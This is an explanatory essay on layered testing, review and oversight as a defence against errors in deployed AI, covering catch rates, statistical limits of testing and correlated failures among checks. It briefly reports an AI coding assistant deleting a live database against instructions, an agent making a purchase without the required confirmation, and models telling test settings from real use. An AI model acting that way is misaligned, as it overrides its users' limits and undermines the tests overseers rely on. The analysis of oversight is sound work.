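# Layers of testing, review and oversight as a defence against errors in deployed AI

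## What counts as a layer, and what counts as catching an error

Layered oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of using several separate checks on an AI system, so that a mistake missed by one may still be caught by another. A developer tests a model before selling it. The organisation that buys it may test it again, try it on a few users first, have staff review its outputs, and take complaints. Outside auditors and regulators may examine both organisations. Supporters expect every model to make some mistakes, so they want the model and its checks to be reliable as a whole. How much the checks add depends on how many errors each one stops, and counting those errors requires first defining what an error is and what it means to stop one.

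A deployed error is a wrong output or action of an AI system in real use, whether or not it leads to harm. A chatbot that misstates a tax deadline has made one even if the user never files a return. Harm is the damage that may follow, such as injury, financial loss or wrongful arrest. A layer is a check that can prevent, detect, contain or repair an error that earlier checks let through. An institutional layer consists of people, procedures and authority, such as a review board that can refuse a launch or a complaints office that can reverse a decision. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) similarly divides the defences of hazardous systems into technical ones, such as backup systems and safety features; human ones, such as training and knowledge; and "organizational, institutional, and regulatory defenses", such as policies, certification and work rules.

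Some things resemble institutional layers but are not. A software filter that blocks any output containing a credit card number is a technical layer. It checks every output instantly, but it cannot investigate why the numbers keep appearing or take the product off the market. A spare component, such as a second server that takes over when the first breaks down, protects only against breakdown. If both servers run the same model, the second will repeat the first one's wrong answer. A written policy is not a layer if nobody applies it.

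Chemical engineers define a layer more strictly than anyone in AI does. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* reserves the term for a device, system or action that can stop a dangerous sequence by itself, unaffected by whatever started the sequence or by the other layers. The entry also requires that someone validate, maintain and audit it. Purdue University's training materials, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, do not count staff training as a layer. They count a human operator only where an alarm sounds at a post that is always staffed, the operator has a procedure and has practised it, and about 20 minutes remain before the danger arrives. Each layer must also cut the risk at least tenfold. A check on AI that stopped a quarter of errors might be worth having even though it would fail that last test. The conditions on the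 operator, however, apply well to AI. "A clinician should review every output" describes a layer only if there is a clinician, a signal, a procedure and enough time.

### One error in an invented hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail and treatment is urgent. The model takes pulse, temperature and blood results from the electronic record, computes a risk score for each patient every hour, and pages a nurse when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose its one flaw is that it relies heavily on a fast pulse to detect sepsis. Beta-blockers, a common family of heart drugs, slow the pulse, so patients who take them get low scores when they develop sepsis, and the model doesn't page a nurse.

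The vendor has the first chance to find this flaw. It tests the model on records from the hospitals that supplied the training data, using records held back from training. If it looks only at overall accuracy, the average hides the flaw. Breaking the results down by medication would have exposed it before any sale.

The hospital then runs a silent trial, in which the model scores live patients for two months without clinicians seeing the scores, and an analyst compares the scores with the eventual diagnoses. Because the patients come from a different place than the training data, the trial also serves as external validation. The heart ward has plenty of patients on beta-blockers but only nine cases of sepsis in the two months, so the model's five misses could be mistaken for chance.

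The results go to a committee that can block the purchase, so its meeting is a release gate. A cardiologist on the committee might ask about those five patients and insist on leaving out the heart ward, or the committee might approve everything because the contract is already signed. If it approves, the hospital can still stage the release, starting with two wards so that any flaw affects sixty patients at first instead of six hundred. This limits the damage, but the hospital will learn nothing about beta-blockers unless one of those wards is the heart ward.

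The kind of error starts to matter at the bedside, where a nurse can catch a false alarm more easily than a missed case. When the model raises a false alarm, the nurse gets a page, examines the patient and can dismiss it. A missed case produces no page to review, so the nurse has to notice unprompted that the patient is grey and confused. The low score on the screen makes this harder because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence.

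Once a month the analyst lists everyone who was diagnosed with sepsis and checks who got a warning. The hospital can then see the gap and change the threshold or switch the model off, which protects later patients but not earlier ones. A regulator that collects reports from forty hospitals might have seen the pattern sooner, because it could combine the nine cases from each. Finally, a family complains that nobody came for six hours. The complaints office can trace the delay to the model only if somebody thinks to check the score log. If it does trace the delay, the hospital can explain what happened, compensate the family and warn the vendor.

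### From reactors to review boards

The idea of stacking defences entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). Engineers began by putting several physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. The barriers needed protection too, as an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency explained in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 1996), so designers added levels of action around them, first three and eventually five. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) dates the first description of all five levels to 1988, two years after Chernobyl.

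The first level is sound design and construction, which keep abnormal operation rare. At the second, control and surveillance systems detect and correct problems. At the third, built-in safety systems handle the accidents that designers foresaw. At the fourth, staff manage severe accidents that exceed the design, and at the fifth, an emergency response outside the plant limits the effects of a release. The group also said that the levels should be independent of one another, and that having the other levels in place does not justify running the plant with one missing. People who borrow the idea tend to omit these two conditions. The group also concluded from Chernobyl that an effective regulator and a safety culture are needed. The concept is still in use, and IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors.

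After a run of disasters in the 1980s, the psychologist James Reason examined why well-defended systems fail. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes active failures, the errors and violations of people at the controls, from latent failures, which designers and managers create long before and which lie dormant until something sets them off. The crew of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* committed an active failure when they left Zeebrugge with the bow doors open. The latent failures were that the crew was overworked and short-handed, and that management was pressing them to keep a tight schedule. In an industry analysis of 180 reports of nuclear plant events, Reason found that operators had initiated only about 8% of the 387 root causes.

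Reason first drew the defences as planes, one behind another, with a "trajectory of opportunity" that must pass through all of them before anyone gets hurt. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, later compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident can happen when the holes momentarily line up. By then the term "latent failures" had become "latent conditions", because a decision can leave a weakness behind without being a mistake. Later writers have criticised the model, partly for being so loose that it fits almost anything. In the invented hospital, the vendor's habit of reporting only average accuracy is a latent condition, and a nurse who walks past the grey patient commits an active failure.

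The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman carried this style of thinking over to AI. Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, listed 15 recommendations at three levels, five to each:

| Level | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Team | Audit trails; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
| Organisation | Leadership commitment to safety; hiring and training for safety; reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
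| Industry | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurance; civil society organisations; professional and research bodies |

Only some of the fifteen items on the list are layers. Testing, review boards and external audits count because each can stop or expose a particular error. Leadership commitment can't do that itself, though a review board may be useless without it. Audit trails help other people find errors, and an insurer mostly pays after the harm, which is repair rather than catching an error. The list is better read as a plan for an institution that could sustain layers than as fifteen successive defences.

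Counting defences on paper is misleading. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which argues for defence in depth at the companies building the most advanced models, describes the near-disaster at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. A bomber broke up in the air and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and only the fourth, a switch, held.

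Defence in depth is now close to standard thinking in AI safety. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it as "a combination of technical, organisational, and societal measures" and illustrate it with Reason's Swiss cheese model. They compare it to protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together cut infections substantially. They endorse the approach but don't prescribe particular layers, because the report makes no policy recommendations. They expect it to help less with systemic risks, such as labour market disruption, than with accidents, malfunctions and misuse.

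### The catch rate

An author of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". One way to state the worth of a single layer is its catch rate, the share of all errors that it stops before harm:

catch rate = coverage × detection × action

Coverage is the share of systems or outputs to which people actually apply the check. Detection is the share of errors in those systems or outputs that the check reveals. Action is the share of revealed errors that someone stops or corrects in time.

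Suppose the invented hospital asks doctors to re-examine patients whom the model has scored as low-risk, and 100 of those scores are wrong. The doctors re-examine 60% of the patients, recognise half of the sepsis they see, and start treatment in time in 80% of the cases they recognise. The catch rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24%. Of the 76 errors that get through, 40 involve patients nobody re-examined, 30 involve patients whom a doctor examined and misjudged, and 6 involve patients whose doctor recognised the problem too late. A hospital that advertised the doctors' 50% detection rate would be claiming about twice what the layer achieves. Perfect detection would raise the catch rate the most, to 48%, compared with 40% for full coverage and 30% for perfect action.

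The multiplication assumes that the share of outputs checked equals the share of errors checked, which is true only when errors are as common among the checked outputs as among the rest. If the doctors pick the 60% of patients who look sickest, they will probably see more than 60% of the errors. If they look only at patients for whom the model sent a page, they will see none of the cases it missed, even if they review every page. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which take time and can wear out the people doing the checking.

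A reviewer who notices an error but cannot stop it has not caught it. Suppose a nurse sees that a score is wrong, but the hospital's rules let only a consultant override it, and no consultant answers that night. The catch rate for that error is zero, even though the nurse detected it. Process engineers know this problem from automatic shutdown systems, which need a sensor, a logic unit and a valve. Even a perfect sensor stops nothing if the valve is stuck. The nurse's observation may still be useful if it reaches someone who fixes the model, but the credit for the errors avoided afterwards goes largely to the reporting system and the people who acted on the report.

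A rollback, in which an operator withdraws a faulty version after it has already hurt some users, is harder to score. It helps to count each error separately rather than score the incident as a whole. If the faulty version would have made 1,000 harmful errors in a year and the operator withdrew it after 50, the rollback prevented 950 and caught none of the first 50. The 950 is an estimate based on a guess about how long the fault would otherwise have continued, and the operator has an incentive to guess high. Treating or compensating the people harmed by the first 50 errors is repair, which is worth doing and counts as a layer, but it doesn't raise the catch rate because the harm has already happened.

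Records should also separate catches from luck. A near miss is an error that came close to causing harm but was stopped or happened to do no damage. Only the errors that were stopped count as catches. If the model misses a patient who needs antibiotics but is already taking them for a bad tooth, no layer should be credited with a catch.

### Why the evidence is thin

A check that works leaves little trace. For example, a doctor re-examines a patient, starts treatment and moves on to the next bed. James Reason, borrowing from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, called reliability "a dynamic non-event" because people keep making small corrections, and the good outcomes that follow draw no attention.

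Hospitals offer the best measurement of how many errors go unreported. *What are incident reports telling us?*, by Westbrook, Li and colleagues, describes an audit of 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals. The auditors found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which 539 were likely to harm a patient. Staff had noticed 118 of those 539, about 22%, and only about seven of the 539 had an incident report. The reports therefore omitted the 421 serious errors that staff never detected and more than a hundred that they did. The hospital that filed more reports had the lower error rate, so ranking the two by reports would have put them in the wrong order. These were human errors, but people probably also fix AI mistakes without recording them.

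Even harm often goes unrecorded. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded harm events that its own reviewers had already identified. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals responded about 266 events, and 49% of the events were missing from their systems. Staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm, so a narrow definition alone can make a hospital look safer. Hospitals can keep better records, but only if logging is part of someone's job. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in New South Wales where pharmacists logged the prescribing errors they had prevented and reported the patterns back to the departments.

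Without such logs, researchers use other methods, such as planting known errors in the outputs and counting how many the reviewers notice. Because the researchers know the total, they can measure detection as a fraction, and action too if they follow each objection through to its outcome. They can't measure coverage this way, because they chose what the reviewers saw. Planted errors may also be cruder than real ones, and reviewers look harder when they suspect a test. Tests of the models themselves have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use.

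Comparing systems with and without a check measures its whole effect, including unplanned ones such as staff growing careless because they trust the check. Randomly assigning the check to some wards and not others gives the strongest evidence. Before-and-after comparisons are more common but weaker. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of prescribing for children, found that staff detected 9.3% of clinical prescribing errors when the hospital used paper, and a significantly higher share after it switched to electronic prescribing. The new system may have made staff more alert, but it may also have changed which errors doctors made or how visibly corrections appeared in the record. Such comparisons seldom show whether coverage, detection or action changed.

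Inquiries after failures supply the detail that both of those methods lack. Reason recounts how investigators of the Zeebrugge sinking and the fire at King's Cross underground station in London traced each disaster past the front-line staff to poor design, conflicting goals and bad management decisions. An inquiry can show exactly how an error got through every layer, but not how often the same layers had stopped errors before, because investigators are called in only after a failure. Reason warned of a related problem in 1990, that the idea of latent failures would have little value if people could identify them only after the accident they had helped to cause.

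## The argument for layers, premise by premise

The case for surrounding a model with several checks rests on five premises. Each can hold for one use of AI and fail for another.

1. No developer can make a model reliable enough on its own for serious uses, or show that it is. A developer would refute this by demonstrating a low enough error rate before release, on cases like those the model will meet, and then seeing that rate hold in service with no checks around the model.
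2. Several imperfect checks stop more errors than one. This is false wherever an extra check leaves the number of errors reaching people unchanged, or raises it because everyone relies on someone else to look.
3. The checks do not all miss the same errors. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures always coincide, ten techniques protect no better than one. The premise is false if whatever slips past one check slips past the rest, and it gets weaker as the overlap grows.
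4. Organisations will run the checks and act on what they find. Evidence that firms routinely skip their own checks, or overrule them when a launch date is near, would refute this.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the cost in money, delay and false alarms. A hospital that spends a year vetting a good sepsis model would be a counterexample if the delay cost more lives than the model's errors would have.

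The cost of the checks also affects whether anyone runs them. Dung and Mai call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax", and point out that a higher tax gives developers more reason to avoid it. But the tax would be unnecessary if the first premise were false, so that premise deserves the closest look.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a vendor runs its sepsis model on a random sample of n patients from the population it will serve, and finds no errors. Let p be the model's true error rate. If the cases are independent of one another, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

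(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no errors in n trials can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no errors would happen less than one time in twenty. A bound of 1 in 100 takes about 300 error-free trials, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. One error among those 30,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. Claiming the 1 in 10,000 bound with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 error-free trials.

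People who monitor the safety of medicines already work this way. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule of three when a side effect of concern never appeared in a drug's trials, and the rule also applies to subgroups. In the invented hospital example, if 2% of the vendor's 30,000 patients take beta-blockers, the test includes only 600 such patients, and the bound for them is 1 in 200.

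Finding no errors also means little unless someone looked for them properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find a claim of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly the study looked for them. With AI, judging the outputs can be harder than collecting the cases. A doctor who spends five minutes checking the output for each of 30,000 patients needs 2,500 hours. If the model errs once in 10,000 cases, the set will contain about three errors, but a doctor who wrongly faults one good output in 1,000 will report about thirty errors that aren't real. A doctor who raises no false alarms but misses the three real errors will report that the model made none.

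The formula also assumes that the sample resembles real use, and public benchmarks usually don't. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests designed to find faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail, which need to reproduce ordinary use. Most hard benchmarks are of the first kind, so their scores don't estimate how often a particular user will meet an error. Two people running the same program can meet errors at very different rates, because one keeps entering the inputs that trigger a fault and the other hardly ever does.

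Counting the faults removed doesn't show how many failures were prevented. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every fifty years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

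Test cases can also be less independent than they look. If a vendor writes 300 questions and has a computer rephrase each one a hundred times, the vendor has 30,000 test items but perhaps not much more evidence than the original 300 would give.

The old sample stops representing the hospital's patients if the hospital opens a heart ward or starts sending the model results from a new blood analyser. Updates also weaken the old evidence, because retraining a model can change its answer to any input, including those it used to get right. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point about ordinary bug fixes in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They saw no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a program, and no way to regain confidence except to run the program for a long time without a failure. The 30,000 clean trials are therefore evidence only about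 the version that passed them. A hospital can rerun its old cases on each new version, which takes little work once the right answers are on file, but if the vendor sees those cases too often it may start fitting the model to them.

### Very high reliability

Aviation engineers have argued about these limits for decades, because civil airliners need systems with less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what someone with no prior knowledge of a program could infer from a long run without failure. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance that the program will run another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours, which is around 115,000 years.

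Running many copies of a program at once shortens testing, but not enough when the reliability requirement is very strict. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli found that testing 10,000 copies against a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights would take about 114 years. They also tried to shorten the test by extrapolating from the bugs that programmers had already removed. For one program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

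Butler and Finelli did find an exception that fits some AI systems well. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same requirement takes about 1.3 years to test. A model that screens loan applications could likewise process a year's worth in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli warned that deciding whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Two decades after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, and said the doubt was now whether the test set-up and the judge of its results can be trusted. They also complained that readers kept attributing to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, when the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

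Airliners have a good safety record, which engineers achieve by examining the design and construction of the software as well as testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain how much this reduces the testing needed. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours of testing without failure justify expecting about another 10n hours without failure. They can then approve the first year of service, when few aircraft are flying, and use that year's experience to justify the next.

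That method needs prior confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can have it about today's AI. A model learns its behaviour from examples, and its inner workings are too opaque for engineers to check as they would check a flight controller. They therefore recommend trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that guard it. For example, a model that recommends insulin doses could be paired with a short conventional program that refuses any dose above a set limit. Engineers can inspect that program line by line, so the claim that no patient will get more than the limit doesn't depend on the model. The claim is narrow, though, because a dose below the limit can still be wrong for the patient.

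Many guards can't be so simple. A guard on a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles, and it probably needs AI to do that. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and suggest using several different guards, each with a simpler one behind it, until the last ones are conventional systems that engineers can verify. They would apply the same idea in the organisation that runs the machine.

These statistics strongly support the first premise where one error in a million is too many, but much less where one in a thousand is acceptable, since many organisations can gather 3,000 good test cases. A model that recommends films, for example, needs no review board. The statistics also concern only what a developer can show. A model might be good enough for a serious use even if nobody can know that it is.

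### Have better models made the checks unnecessary?

The most obvious alternative to layers is to improve the model until it no longer needs them. Nobody has to catch an error that the model never makes, and one improvement benefits every user without taking up reviewers' time. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "trustworthiness" perspective, and its methods include careful training, fine-tuning and automated examination of the model. Supporters of a more ambitious version, Guaranteed Safe AI, want mathematical guarantees about what a system will do. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as speculative. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ.

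They also had data on how reliability gains slow in conventional software. As testers removed bugs from a command and control system, its average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers found the frequent faults early. The rare ones took longer to find, and removing them improved reliability less. But this is one program from more than thirty years ago, and AI developers have ways to improve a model other than fixing one failure at a time, so evidence from current models is more useful.

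Early in 2026 that evidence favoured the sceptics. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. The researchers measured whether an agent got the same result on repeated runs, whether it coped with rephrased instructions and failing tools, and whether its stated confidence matched its success. They scored the severity of rule-breaking separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% can still have a good average. Over the two years, accuracy had risen much faster than reliability.

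Newer models have changed that picture. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times:

| Model | Success on a single attempt | Estimated chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% |

Here consistency improved far more than accuracy. An office that ran such a task every working day could now expect a faultless month on nearly half of the tasks, up from about an eighth. The remaining errors are also different. GPT-6 Astra's two figures can be so close only if it gets nearly half the tasks right almost every time and most of the others wrong most of the time. Trying again won't fix many of those. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, has a category in which 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts. A buyer can at least find failures that recur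 like this in a trial and give those tasks to people.

People also respond to better models by giving them longer jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. With a tenth of the error rate, it succeeds about 90% of the time, but on a 1,000-step task its success rate is again about 37%. Real agents can do worse than this calculation suggests. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026), larger models made fewer errors per step, but none was perfect on any non-trivial task, and average accuracy on long tasks fell from 58% in the first third of the steps to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after a first mistake.

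Wider use can also increase the total number of errors, even when each use becomes safer. A model that errs once in 1,000 uses makes 1,000 errors in a million uses. If its successor errs once in 10,000 uses but people use it 50 million times, it makes 5,000 errors.

Progress weakens the first premise for any task that stays the same, and an organisation with good evidence about such a task can reasonably drop some of its checks. Keeping those checks out of habit would be a mistake. But organisations mostly seem to use better models for harder work and more of it, and for that they need new evidence. A model that completes 20 runs in a row on fewer than half of its tasks is also still far less reliable than a hospital or a bank would accept without supervision.

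### Harmless tasks, liability and resilience

Other rival approaches are meant to reduce the harm from the errors that models will go on making. Safety engineers have long preferred to remove a danger rather than guard against it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a designer facing a fire hazard should first try to remove the fuel and the sources of ignition. A sprinkler system comes second because it can fail in its own ways. The equivalent for AI is to arrange the task so that a wrong output can do no damage. Designers can give an agent only the permissions it needs, make its actions reversible, and have the system default to a safe state when something goes wrong.

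Restricting what an AI system can do is often the best first step. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Without permission to delete, it could not have done so, however badly it misread its instructions. They also mention OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the required user confirmation, so designed limits can fail as well. An institution also has to set the permissions and refuse when a busy team asks to loosen them. And some tasks are valuable only because their output has consequences. A sepsis warning that could never affect treatment would be harmless but useless, and the hours lost to a missed case cannot be recovered.

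A more permissive approach relies on liability and quick repair. Companies may release their products, but they must pay for the harm and fix faults as they appear. A company knows its product better than a regulator does, and if it has to pay, it can choose the cheapest precautions that work. Self-driving cars offer some support for this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the safer companies have done better in that market, and that losing its licence was a large part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. A statistical model cited by Bloomfield and Rushby supports repair. In it, finding and fixing faults makes an aircraft fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some of the fixes are imperfect.

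Both remedies depend on someone tracing the harm to its cause. This is fairly easy after a car crash but much harder with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms have done, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. They list uncertain causation among liability's main weaknesses, along with the risk that fear of lawsuits will hold back useful technology. The family in the invented hospital can sue over the model only if somebody checks the score log. Repair likewise needs people to report and investigate failures, as airlines must. Liability therefore looks more like a reason for companies to maintain layers than a replacement for them, and it comes too late for the first people harmed.

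The broadest alternative is resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor make the centre of their policy. They take the term from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They want society to prepare to absorb accidents and attacks whose details nobody can predict. Against AI-written phishing emails, for instance, they would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, since a model's instructions to write a persuasive email don't reveal whether a marketer or a thief will send it. They also want early warning systems, reports of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers.

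Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of some layers. If a person must approve every AI decision, they argue, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the reviewer either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less careful competitor. They also repeat the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's warning that a "procedure fetish" in government can make agencies lose the legitimacy their procedures were meant to secure. These are serious objections to the fourth and fifth premises. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend auditing and monitoring, so they object to particular checks and to how much is expected of them.

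Resilience also has gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby use it for systems whose failures society can tolerate and learn from. They say it does not apply directly where the harm would be irreversible, although its methods could still give early warning. Building resilience also takes many organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the US government's efforts have been underwhelming, because resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and the federal government is not good at these. A hospital that installs a sepsis model this year can't count on having any of that in place, though it can decide who will check the scores.

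## How much several imperfect checks catch together

An error gets through a set of layers only if every layer misses it. If the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, the share of errors that gets through is the product of the layers' miss rates. The doctors in the invented hospital catch 24% of the wrong low scores, so they miss 76%. Adding an independent layer that misses half of the wrong low scores would cut the share that gets through to 0.76 × 0.5 = 38%.

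Multiplying the failure rates of many mediocre checks gives a tiny number, which can make the combination look very reliable. The ten techniques that Dung and Mai imagine are a billion times more likely to all fail together if their failures always coincide than if their failures are independent. The difference is large even for two checks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If they err independently, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases. If the worse checker is wrong whenever the better one is, both are wrong on 5% of cases, and adding the worse checker catches no further errors.

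### Why separate checks miss the same errors

Keeping checkers apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but it isn't enough to make their checks independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs that separate teams write to the same requirements, and the argument applies equally well to reviewers and tests.

It starts from the fact that some cases are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses case x, and let p be the average of θ(x) over all cases, which is the miss rate of a typical checker. On any one case, two separately chosen checkers do miss independently, so the chance that both miss case x is θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all cases. Since the variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

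joint miss rate = p² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of difficulty across cases. The product rule gives only the p². It is right only if σ² is zero, which requires every case to be equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate the result with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. Neither coin affects the other, so the extra agreement comes only from the shared condition.

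The gap can be much larger. Suppose 90% of errors are easy and a checker misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and a checker misses half of them. One check misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of errors. Two checks both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%.

| Number of separate checks | Errors that all miss, if independent | Errors that all miss, with easy and hard cases |
|---|---|---|
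| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.25% |
| 10 | about 1 in 2 trillion | about 1 in 10,000 |

The first check removes nearly all the easy errors, so about 85% of the errors that reach the second check are hard ones. A check that catches 94% of errors in a fresh sample catches only 57% of those it receives when it comes second. To find out what an extra check adds, a hospital should therefore test it on errors that the existing checks missed.

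"Hard" here covers anything that makes a miss more likely. If doctors and pharmacists are both short-staffed at night, an error at 3 a.m. is a hard case for both, however obvious it is.

Eckhardt and Lee were mainly interested in voting, where several programs run at once and the majority answer wins. In one of their calculations, the average program failed twice in 10,000 runs. A vote among five programs cut failures about a hundredfold, but would have cut them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, where five would have been enough with independent failures. Voting can even make errors more likely when most programmers get an input wrong. If 60% do, a majority of three programs will be wrong 65% of the time. If any one of the three could block the output, the error would get through only when all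 three were wrong, which is 22% of the time. Layers usually work in this second way, which lets a single correct check stop an error but also causes more false alarms.

### Choosing checks that differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the checkers come from the same population, so that each case has a single difficulty. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption. If two checks use different methods, A and B, a case can be hard for one and easy for the other, and the formula becomes

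joint miss rate = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. If cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the two checks do better than independent ones.

Pairing the check from the table with one that uses a different method can let far fewer errors through than pairing it with another of the same kind. If the new check also misses half of a hard 10% of errors and 1% of the rest, but its hard 10% doesn't overlap with the first check's, each check still misses 5.9% of errors on its own. Together they miss 0.11% (2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01²). That is about a third of the 0.35% they would miss if they were independent, and less than a twentieth of the 2.5% that two checks of the same kind would miss.

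A much weaker check can also catch more of the remaining errors than a strong one that duplicates an existing check. A check that missed 20% of errors of every sort would leave 0.059 × 0.2 = 1.2%, half of what would remain after adding a second copy of the check that misses 5.9%. In the invented hospital, a second sepsis model that also relied on a fast pulse would miss the same patients on beta-blockers, even if another vendor had built it. A nurse who looks for grey or confused patients might miss more cases overall but catch more of the cases among patients on beta-blockers.

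Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for AI research, arguing that researchers should often prefer a safety technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more dependable one that fails when the others do. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in what AI can do, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. They reasoned from how the techniques work, since nobody has measured their joint failures.

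Checks can also become more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper that Littlewood co-wrote, models the debugging of several versions of a program. Each version becomes more reliable, but the versions may become less diverse. If engineers tune two checks on the same test cases, for instance, they will tend to remove the same weaknesses from both and leave the same ones in place.

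### Twenty-seven programs, and then forty-eight

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. They generated a different set for each program, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they trusted.

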